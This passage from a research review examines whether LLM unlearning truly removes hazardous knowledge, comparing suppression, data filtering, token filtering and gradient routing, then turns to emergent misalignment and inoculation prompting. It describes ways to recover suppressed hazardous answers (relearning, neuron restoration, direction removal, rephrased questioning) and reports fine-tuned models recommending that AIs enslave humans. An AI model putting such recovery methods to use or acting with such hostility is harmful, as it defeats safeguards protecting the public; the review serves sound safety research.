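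Another way to avoid reteaching the knowledge is to train the model on an unrelated subject. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing about weapons or hacking, raised scores on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, for five of the six unlearning methods tested. For one method, general ability also rose, which could explain the gain. Only 40–47% of the recovered answers appeared genuine when read, and the rest contained contradictory reasoning or broken text. Multiple-choice scores can therefore exaggerate recovery as well as forgetting.

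### Two students of one ignorant teacher

Unlearning methods usually have to guess what an ignorant model would answer, so rapid relearning might only mean that they guessed badly. Lee and colleagues removed the guesswork by training an ignorant model and using its actual outputs as the target. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean.
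2. They trained a teacher of the same design on the English alone.
3. They trained two students to reproduce the teacher's outputs on both English and Korean text. One student started with the weights of the bilingual model and the other with random weights.
4. They trained the teacher and both students on Korean for 500 steps and recorded how quickly each improved.

In step 3, training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's:

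loss = average over the text of Σ T(v) × ln[T(v) / S(v)]

T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to v as the next token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If only two tokens were possible, and the teacher assigned them 0.9 and 0.1 while the student assigned them 0.5 each, the loss would be about 0.37. The loss fell almost to zero for both students, so on this text they behaved practically like a model that had never seen Korean.

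The student that began with bilingual weights relearned Korean much faster than the teacher learned it, while the student that began with random weights learned at about the teacher's pace. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern at every learning rate they tried, and in a second version in which the teacher had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division.

The students' outputs agreed before the last step, so the difference must have been in their weights. Better targets do not solve the problem, because even exact targets left the knowledge easy to recover.

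Two versions of the retraining standard also give different results in this experiment. The student with bilingual weights has unlearned Korean almost perfectly when only outputs are compared, a test Yoon and colleagues accept. It fails the (ε, δ) definition, which compares whole models, because retraining practically never produces weights that relearn Korean so fast. Applying the retraining standard to open models requires the stricter comparison, since people who download a model can train it further.

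These were very small models, and Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training data. The result may not hold to the same degree for a few isolated facts in a large model.

### Why a fresh network helps

The student that began with bilingual weights could achieve a low loss through small changes that kept Korean out of its outputs, and nothing in the training rewarded it for removing its remaining knowledge of Korean. A network with random weights starts with no knowledge of Korean and learns only what the teacher's outputs express.

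Developers don't usually have a teacher model that never learned the ability, so Lee and colleagues repeated the distillation with teachers whose ability had only been suppressed. The new students relearned it much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

The quality of the suppression affected how well the distilled student resisted relearning. In the arithmetic experiment, MaxEnt, which trains the model towards maximum uncertainty on the forget set, left 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU left 62% and 6.8%, and the student distilled from the RMU model resisted relearning less well than the one distilled from the MaxEnt model.

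The drawback is compute. Distilling into random weights means training a whole model again, though on unlabelled text. The cheaper variant, which damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation, falls somewhere between suppression and a fresh start. Lee and colleagues scored it as

robustness = (P_repaired − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed)

where each P is a model's performance on the removed ability after relearning. Suppose, with invented figures, that relearning brings the suppressed model back to 80% accuracy, the repaired one to 35% and a model trained on filtered data to 20%. The robustness is then (35 − 80) / (20 − 80), or 0.75. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with the compute spent. For arithmetic, the gains became meaningful only when the damage shrank the weights by 55% or more.

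Two other methods designed to resist relearning used less compute, but 500 steps of training undid much of their effect. One looks for weights that can be changed slightly without much effect on the outputs, and the other adds noise to the model's internal representation of the unwanted subject.

### What the neurons show

Lee and colleagues inferred what a model's weights held from how fast the model relearned. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, directly examined the components of public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge.

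According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a news report on the study, some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the usual test, where the model picks A, B, C or D. When Shone and Dunlap removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

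The value of this count as evidence depends on how a model trained without the hazardous data would rank the same answers. Such a model might rank many correct answers first using only ordinary knowledge of computers. The experiments that altered the models provide stronger evidence.

In this work, a neuron is a unit that becomes active for certain inputs and then adds a fixed vector to the signal passing through the model. Each model had about 460,000 neurons. In several models, restoring a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

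Restoring a neuron brings back part of the original model, so it could in principle bring back the knowledge too. That seems unlikely to explain many of the answers, because a few dozen neurons are probably too few to hold a whole subject. In a companion study, removing a single fact meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested.

For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the evidence is clearer. Cybersecurity questions shifted the internal signal of these unlearned models in one common direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed that direction, the models ranked the correct answer first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%. One direction can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the unlearning had apparently obstructed the answers rather than removed them.

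They found that unlearning methods obstructed the model's answers in two ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity acted like the trigger of a backdoor and disrupted the model's computation. The methods that did best on the usual test worked this way. Others, including NPO, let the model arrive at the answer and then suppressed it in the last layers by amplifying neurons that are active on all text. These neurons became 3 to 50 times more active, and hundreds of times more active in one method.

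*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why suppressing knowledge late in the model leaves it in place. It divides a model into a backbone, which builds an internal representation, and a decoder, which turns the representation into words. A method can make the decoder insensitive to the answer, so that the outputs reveal almost nothing. But the information in the representation depends only on the backbone, so changing the decoder cannot remove it. The argument applies less strongly to methods such as RMU, which alter the layers that build the representation.

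One attempt at internal inspection, however, suggests that the knowledge may be gone. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a readout that detects answers a model knows but does not give. It worked on models that were instructed or trained to conceal what they knew. After unlearning with RMU or NPO, it detected no more knowledge than it did for items the model had never known.

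That could mean the knowledge is gone. But RMU scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, so a readout that depends on activations may fail even if the weights still store the facts. The paper calls these methods erasure because no prompt recovers the answers. It acknowledges that light fine-tuning can bring some of them back, so this report classes the methods as suppression.

### High scores and leaking answers

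There is also evidence against the claim that prompts cannot recover the answers. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on TOFU's biographies of 200 invented authors, then used four methods, including RMU and NPO, to make it forget two of those authors. Microsoft, which employs three of the paper's eight authors, presented the work in a November post on its research blog, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

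Several unlearning methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on TOFU's main measure, which compares the unlearned model with one trained without data about the two authors. Gupta and colleagues then had another language model rephrase the 40 questions about these authors, for example as role play or hypothetical cases, and revise the attempts that failed. A judge model rated how much of the true answer each response revealed. Depending on the method, 72.8% to 84.3% of responses counted as leaks, compared with 87.5% for the model with no unlearning.

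TOFU came out best in Yoon and colleagues' audit, but it compares only the probabilities that models assign to given answers to plainly worded questions. A model can match the retrained one on this measure and still differ in other ways. The score is also less demanding than it looks, because it is the p-value of a statistical test. A value near 1 means that the test found no difference, and a test with only 40 questions is less likely to find one.

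The leakage figures have weaknesses too. A response counted as a leak if it scored above 0.2 on the judge's scale, so a partial answer was enough. When people checked ten of the judge's decisions, they agreed with seven. The figures also need a comparison with a model that was never trained on text about the two authors, because some of the questions were multiple-choice and such a model would sometimes guess the right answer. If that model leaked in 20% of its responses to the same questioning, even the best of the four methods would have removed only about a fifth of what the original model had learned about the authors. If it leaked in 70%, the best method would have removed most of that knowledge, but the worst would have removed less than a fifth.

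Plain questions in seven other languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of cases. The methods therefore did more than block particular English sentences, unless the model could never answer well in those languages, since it was trained on text about the authors only in English.

Deeb and Roger found that tests of unlearning may overestimate its robustness when they use facts taught in an extra round of fine-tuning rather than facts from pretraining. TOFU uses such fine-tuning to teach the model about fictitious authors. Knowledge of a real author, learned in pretraining, might therefore be harder to remove.

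Changing the question in other ways has similar effects. Proud and Fram applied RMU to a late layer of two models, which lowered accuracy on geography to between 47% and 60% when they measured which completion the model assigned the highest probability. When they instead asked about each candidate separately and compared the probabilities of "yes", the model chose correctly for every fact they tested. The edits had passed the completion test even though they left the facts in the model and did more collateral damage than Proud and Fram allowed.

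Indirect questions can also recover facts that direct questions do not. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compares questions about a single fact with questions that require several linked facts. An invented example of a linked question is asking where a book's author was born after the model has unlearned who wrote the book. For five unlearning methods, including RMU and NPO, the linked questions recovered more of the unlearned knowledge in most of the models tested. This suggests that the methods mainly block the most direct route to a fact.

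### When an apparent leak is not one

Some evidence that knowledge survives does not hold up under closer examination. In another experiment, Proud and Fram trained a model to refuse geography questions, and to name a plausible wrong place if an attacker removed the refusal. It refused all 159 questions. They had a much smaller model propose candidate answers and asked the refusing model about each one. When the true answer was among the candidates, the refusing model picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the unaltered model.

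This result could reflect either knowledge behind the larger model's refusal or good guesses by the small model, and the test could not separate the two. Over all 159 questions, the procedure was right 83.7% of the time, while the small model's majority answer was right 85.2% of the time. The larger model may still have known the answers, but an attacker would have gained nothing by asking it.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer raise a similar difficulty. After unlearning, such a model may leave a name out of its answer but still include it in its reasoning, and evaluators have taken this as a sign that the weights still hold the knowledge. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) replaced the reasoning with a short unrelated text without changing the weights. In one run, this lowered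 the rate of correct answers by as much as the whole gap between reasoning and answer. The gap can therefore depend on the text that precedes the answer, so its size is a poor measure of what the weights contain.

### A method that resists relearning

Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), a method that Sondej and Yang published in 2025, is the most serious challenge to the view that edits only suppress knowledge. They argue that ordinary unlearning is fragile because it targets representations that are too general. When a model processes a sentence about a virus, much of its activity represents grammar or general biology. An update that weakens all of this harms the model, and later training on almost any text can undo the damage.

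In a single layer, the unlearning update is proportional to a product of two vectors:

update ∝ g aᵀ

Here a is the layer's input while the model processes the hazardous text, and g is the gradient at the layer's output. Before computing the update, CIR finds the directions that many such inputs and gradients have in common and removes them from both vectors, which leaves the parts specific to the fact. If a were (9, 1) and the first coordinate were the common direction, CIR would use (0, 1).

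Sondej and Yang report that, for hazardous facts in Llama-3.1-8B, CIR lowered accuracy after relearning by at least 30 times as much as the best competing method, with far less damage to general performance. If other groups confirm this, the claim that no edit that takes little compute can resist relearning is too strong, at least for facts. Das and Roy's finding that knowledge returned more slowly after selective edits also suggests this.

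Such a multiple is hard to interpret, though, when the competing method achieves almost nothing. If that method leaves accuracy after relearning half a percentage point below the original model's, a reduction 30 times as large is 15 points. A model that began at 70% would still score 55%, far above guessing. The comparison shows that CIR works better than other methods, but measuring how much knowledge it leaves behind requires a comparison with a model that lacks that knowledge.

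### What result would settle it

No failed attempt at recovery proves removal, because a stronger attempt might succeed. A fair comparison could still settle the matter for most purposes. It would take the original model, the unlearned model and a retraining reference of the same size that never saw the material. All three would go through the same brief training on some of the removed facts, then answer questions about other, independent ones. From their accuracies after this training one can calculate

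remaining share = (unlearned − reference) / (original − reference)

If the original model scored 60%, the reference model 30% and the unlearned model 35%, the unlearned model would keep 5 of the 30 points that separate the other two, or about 17% of the knowledge. If this share stayed near zero after several kinds and strengths of relearning, that would be good evidence that the knowledge had been removed. A share well above zero would show that it had only been suppressed, however low the model scored before relearning.

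Tests should use the model in the form people will run. Developers usually release weights at lower numerical precision than they train with, and rounding can erase small changes. At the precision Proud and Fram studied, the closest values to a weight of 0.0123 are about 0.00006 away, so rounding erases any change smaller than half that distance. In some of their runs, the effect of unlearning on the model's probabilities was between 2.3 and 7.2 times smaller in the released form than during training. Rounding can also undo relearning. After the gentlest relearning of Perl, the lower-precision version lost 82% of the regained performance, but after stronger relearning it lost almost none. Rounding therefore doesn't reliably prevent relearning, and it can mislead anyone who tests only the training version.

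Lee and colleagues' freshly initialized student models came close to passing a comparison with a reference model trained without the material, in tests on Korean and arithmetic. For hazardous knowledge in a large model, the reference is the expensive part of the comparison because it requires pretraining another model of that size without the material.

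## Can hazardous knowledge be kept out or confined during training?

Researchers who study data filtering, which means leaving chosen documents out before training starts, routinely train that expensive reference model. If a developer leaves out every document that supports an ability, the result is by definition the reference model for disposition removal, A(D∖S_full), and the aims of erasing the data's influence and erasing the disposition coincide. The model never learned the ability, so its weights hold no suppressed version that brief training could restore.

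Filtering then depends on finding the documents. In the invented corpus, a filter that caught only 950 of the 1,000 flattery documents would change nothing. Real corpora contain hundreds of millions of documents, so a program has to sort them. Its recall is the share of relevant documents it catches, and its precision is the share of caught documents that are relevant.

### Leaving out whole documents

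O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a filter for the biology that the WMDP benchmark covers. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without the filter, which has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data.
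2. A small classifier reads the rest and discards those it judges hazardous.

In a labelled test set, the list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it caught were hazardous. The classifier puts much of the harmless text back. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on data filtered by the first stage alone, which discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

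| Filter | Hazardous biology, four options shown | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| First stage only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| First stage only, then both stages in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

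Random guessing scores 25% on either biology test. For the first, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. This matters because always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's full biology test.

When the models rated each answer separately, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. When they saw all four options together, they kept 50% to 58% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, perhaps because general biology and patterns in the options still helped them. Circuit breaking, which like RMU disrupts a finished model's activations on hazardous text, produced slightly lower scores than filtering on this second test. The filtered models' scores on it are some evidence that near-chance scores after unlearning, such as RMU's, are too low, although the filter will have missed some documents.

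O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on biology papers from WMDP's forget set, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run many more. They expect good training data to be harder to get, and note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

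Filtering did not help when the missing information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, as Shumailov and colleagues' argument about in-context learning would predict. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the abstract. The practical importance of this is debatable, because a person who can find the right paper for the model can also read it, so the model may add little.

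O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false biology, aiming to do more than leave them ignorant. This gave no clear advantage over filtering, and it often raised scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

### A filter that looked better than it was

Anthropic ran its own experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions "by 33% relative", without a significant drop on any harmless test. The raw scores were 33.7% before and 30.8% after, and the percentage refers to the lead over guessing:

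(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The unfiltered model knew so little of the subject that the test could show only a very small effect. Two-thirds of that model's small lead also remained. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the lost third.

Chen and colleagues' comparison of six kinds of classifier is more informative. The classifiers ranged from simple searches for hazardous names to a large language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions on what to flag. Sonnet did best on labelled test documents, scoring 0.96 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines precision and recall. A much smaller model that they had fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Sonnet needed too much compute to read a whole corpus, so they used the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. With the second step, filtering slightly increased the hazardous score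 instead of lowering it. They think the test documents, which a language model had written, may have differed too much from real training data.

A classifier's accuracy on labelled documents is therefore a poor guide to what the trained model will know. This also applies to the 98% recall in *Deep Ignorance*. The labelled documents there were mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, though O'Brien and colleagues added some ordinary web text for variety.

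### Leaving out parts of documents

Otherwise harmless documents can also contain hazardous passages. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from English web pages that quoted a few French sentences. A filter that works on whole documents must keep or discard such a page in full.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to keep out medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. They labelled tokens with a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features with recognisable meanings, then trained a small classifier on those labels. They tested two ways of using the classifier. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them.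 In removal, a placeholder replaces the tokens, so the model doesn't read them either.

The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. This measure favours token filtering, because the method directly stops the model from learning to produce medical words. Rathi and Radford also used medical exam questions, which are a fairer test, and models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two of the exams. Token filtering slightly lowered accuracy in biology but not in more distant subjects.

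Further training needed 13 times as many tokens to bring a model back to the unfiltered model's level in medicine after removal as after RMU. It needed 3 times as many after loss masking but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering, a far smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*. The cause is unclear because the subjects, model sizes and measures all differ. Medical information may be scattered more widely across the web than expert virology, in which case a document filter would miss more of it.

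A model that knows little about a subject could be hard to control when someone asks about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. Models trained with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. Models trained with document filtering refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that token filtering makes the task easy because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily set different rules for each.

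The classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford flipped more labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Setting the classifier to discard anything doubtful compensated for errors but lowered performance in all areas. Larger models were less affected by the stricter filtering because they could learn neighbouring subjects from the harmless text that remained.

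### Confining knowledge to weights that can go

Filtering also leaves the model without this knowledge for every user, including a vaccine researcher who needs virology. Gradient routing lets the model learn the subject but is meant to confine that learning to one part of the network. *Gradient Routing* explains that the developer decides which data may update which parts.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small group of weights in every layer for the target subject and treat the rest as shared. Each piece of training text then follows one of three rules:

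| Label on the text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target subject, such as biology | All | Reserved only |
| Another subject | Shared only | Shared only |
| None | All | All |

Suppose a sentence about cells would normally add 0.03 to a shared weight and 0.02 to a reserved one. If the sentence has the biology label, the training program makes only the second change. Under the rule for other subjects, the shared weights learn to work without the reserved ones. After training, the developer sets all the reserved weights to zero, which should remove the model's knowledge of biology. REM, which adds new neurons to absorb corrupted examples, applies a similar idea to a finished model.

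The main advantage over filtering comes from the third rule. Early in training, the labelled texts make the reserved weights specialise in the subject. The model then also uses those weights to process unlabelled texts on the same subject, so training on these texts changes the reserved weights more than the others. Researchers call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues observed it in the size of the updates. Relative to their own size, the reserved weights changed far more in response to text on the target subject than to other text, even without masking.

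They measured how much gets past it by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the reserved weights were gone, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, so

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

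Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses. With selective gradient masking, leakage fell as Shilov and colleagues scaled the model from 8 to 64 million parameters.

In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues used real labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove knowledge of biology. They compared selective gradient masking with a weak filter, which left out articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Selective gradient masking left models worse at biology than either filter did when their other knowledge was equal. It also preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter. Training needed about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the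 same general performance.

Further training restored biology performance to the unfiltered model's level after 50 steps for RMU, 325 for the weak filter, and 350 for both the strict filter and selective gradient masking. Masking's small lead over the weak filter may partly reflect the masked model's slightly weaker general performance. When Shilov and colleagues started the weakly filtered model from an earlier checkpoint that matched the masked model's general performance, the two models relearned biology at a similar pace in the later stages.

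### Modules for four subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this idea to several subjects in one model. Most of them work at AE Studio, which carried out the research with Anthropic. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives each subject its own small group of added neurons in every layer. A developer can keep a subject's module for trusted users and delete it for everyone else.

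In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The four modules can each be on or off, which gives 16 configurations. They mainly measured the five with at most one module on, and compared them with five models trained on separately filtered data.

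They report performance as a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to reach the same error / the ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 1 means a model predicts a subject as well as an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.6 means it does as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. Even perfect filtering doesn't bring the ratio to zero, because general knowledge of language helps with any text. In a smaller test on children's stories, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines scored 0.65 on them, and GRAM with its deadlines module deleted scored 0.61.

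On the four real subjects, GRAM did nearly as well as filtering, both before and after brief further training on the removed subjects, and used a fifth of the compute. The unlearning method MaxEnt lost most of its effect after the same further training. Training a filtered model first and then adding a small set of extra weights for each subject was simpler than GRAM and did about as well. However, it got worse when several sets were active together, whereas GRAM's virology performance stayed the same with all four modules on.

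With only half of the data labelled, GRAM had a ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, against 0.85 for both filtering and the add-on weights. Filtering treated unlabelled text as general text, so the model learned hazardous subjects from it. Roland and colleagues think absorption explains GRAM's lead. However, the labels were missing at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss documents that look unusual, which a module may also fail to absorb. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a question for later work.

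GRAM also separates the two aims of unlearning. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the shared weights as frozen whenever the model learns from a hazardous subject. But in the 800-million-parameter experiment, the shared weights learned from about half of the batches on such subjects, because some sharing makes the model more competent when the module is on. Deleting the virology module therefore removes much of the ability but leaves some influence of the virology papers in the rest of the network. That may be acceptable to a developer who worries about misuse, but it would not satisfy an author who wants a paper's influence removed, even if the model were no better at virology than a filtered model.

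### Will larger models behave the same way?

Roland and colleagues repeated their comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, and with both methods the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as models grew. Larger models also recovered less under further training. This is partly because the test used the same half a million tokens at every size, which was a smaller share of the training data for larger models. *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as many tokens. The largest sizes had only one run each, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters was an outlier.

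The ratio is relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. So as filtered models get larger, they could fall further behind their unfiltered counterparts and still become more useful to an attacker.

Missed documents could become a bigger problem as corpora grow, because a filter with the same recall leaves more of them in the data. Shilov and colleagues infer from Souly and colleagues' poisoning results that larger models will need more accurate filters. The inference is uncertain, since the poisoned documents all taught one simple rule, while hazardous knowledge consists of many separate facts. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as model size increased, up to 1.8 billion parameters. They warn that the trend could reverse once models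 can learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from examples that a search tool supplies.

Most of the evidence on token filtering and gradient routing also comes from measuring how well models predict text. This is a reasonable proxy for ability in small models, but it doesn't show whether someone could use a model to carry out a harmful task. Roland and colleagues don't know how GRAM would interact with the later training that turns a model into an assistant. That training might weaken the separation between modules.

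### Neighbouring knowledge

In each of these experiments, the damage was mainly to related sciences. Chen and colleagues found that strict filters hurt ordinary chemistry and biology first. In the Wikipedia experiment, even the weak filter, which removed only biology, made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Even a filter that worked correctly would cause this loss, because a model that has read no biology would know less medicine.

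How much a subject overlaps with others also affects unlearning in finished models. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models in which biology is mixed with other knowledge to different degrees, depending on the share of training steps that used selective gradient masking. It reports that unlearning causes more collateral damage where the mixing is greater. Training can thus make later removal easier, at least for a subject the developer chose in advance.

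Some hazardous abilities may be impossible to keep out or confine. Roland and colleagues accept that there may be no method that cleanly separates a dangerous ability from a desired one when the two overlap heavily. The four subjects they tested made up 1% of their general data and came from specialist papers and code. The ability to plan an experiment or reason about a mechanism doesn't come from a distinct set of documents like this, just as the ability to detect edges doesn't come from a distinct set of photographs.

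Tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, may be another exception. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained on text without toxic content are sometimes less robust after safety training than other models. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small set of documents but not for tendencies, which a model can show without knowing anything precise.

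### What developers say they filter

Developers already filter some hazards out of the training data for production models. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI stated in its documentation for an open-weights model that it had removed harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-5* describes filters that reduce personal information and classifiers that help keep out harmful or sensitive content, including sexual material involving minors. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual or other explicit content, and sensitive personal data. It leaves more specific detection of "individual harms" to future training runs.

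Confinement is further from use. Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any production model and is not sure it ever will. In July 2026, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named the research among promising ways to make open-weights models safer, according to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*. Deleting the modules before release would suit such models because nobody could then switch the modules back on.

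Outsiders can't judge how well the production filters work. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none said precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had tested the result. Stella Biderman, a co-author, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining for competitive reasons and out of concern over copyright.

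## Which training data give a model its values?

Developers can filter hazardous virology out of training data by looking for papers about viruses. Malice is harder to filter out because they would have to know which documents teach it, and experiments since 2025 show that a model can learn malice from data in which no single example expresses it.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data pointed out the flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and recommended that AIs enslave humans. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with human values or its developers' intentions.

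Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Before fine-tuning, it almost never gave such answers. Models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

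Training on insecure code misaligns some models but not others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23 percentage points, but cites an earlier test that found no such effect in the open model Qwen3-32B. Other training data can also cause misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that wrong advice in several other fields caused stronger misalignment than insecure code did, and that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues produced some misalignment by training on odd tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not by training on popular tastes.

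These results are a problem for Triantafillou and colleagues' definition of disposition removal, whose reference model trains on everything except the examples that show the behaviour. None of the 6,000 coding examples shows hostility to humans, so a search for hostile examples would find nothing to leave out, and the reference model would be as hostile as the original. The definition can only work here if S_full includes every example that supports the trait, including those that don't show it, and nobody can find those just by reading for hostile content.

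### The same code, written for a teacher

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests again. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned in the original tests.

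The answers in the teaching dataset contained the same insecure code, so the flaws alone cannot explain the hostility. Betley and colleagues suggested that training favours whatever explains the answers. Someone who adds security flaws to a stranger's program without saying so is probably careless or malicious, while someone who writes them for a teacher is being helpful. Learning such differences would help a model predict text from many kinds of writers, because they affect what a writer is likely to say next.

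Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching control data and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. But when they reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, compared with almost none for models trained on secure code. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed, at 0.3%. So in some models, giving a good reason for the insecure code limits misalignment to contexts that resemble the training data but doesn't prevent it.

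### Changing the instruction during training

Tan and colleagues turned the idea behind the teaching control into a method called inoculation prompting. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes it after training.

In their simplest test, they trained a model to answer mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, and it picked up both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the trained model answered almost entirely in English but still often used capitals.

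Tan and colleagues explain this by how surprising the answers are. Training changes a model in proportion to its errors, and a common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The error is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 without the instruction and −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.1 with it. Training with the instruction therefore does little to make the model use Spanish more in general.

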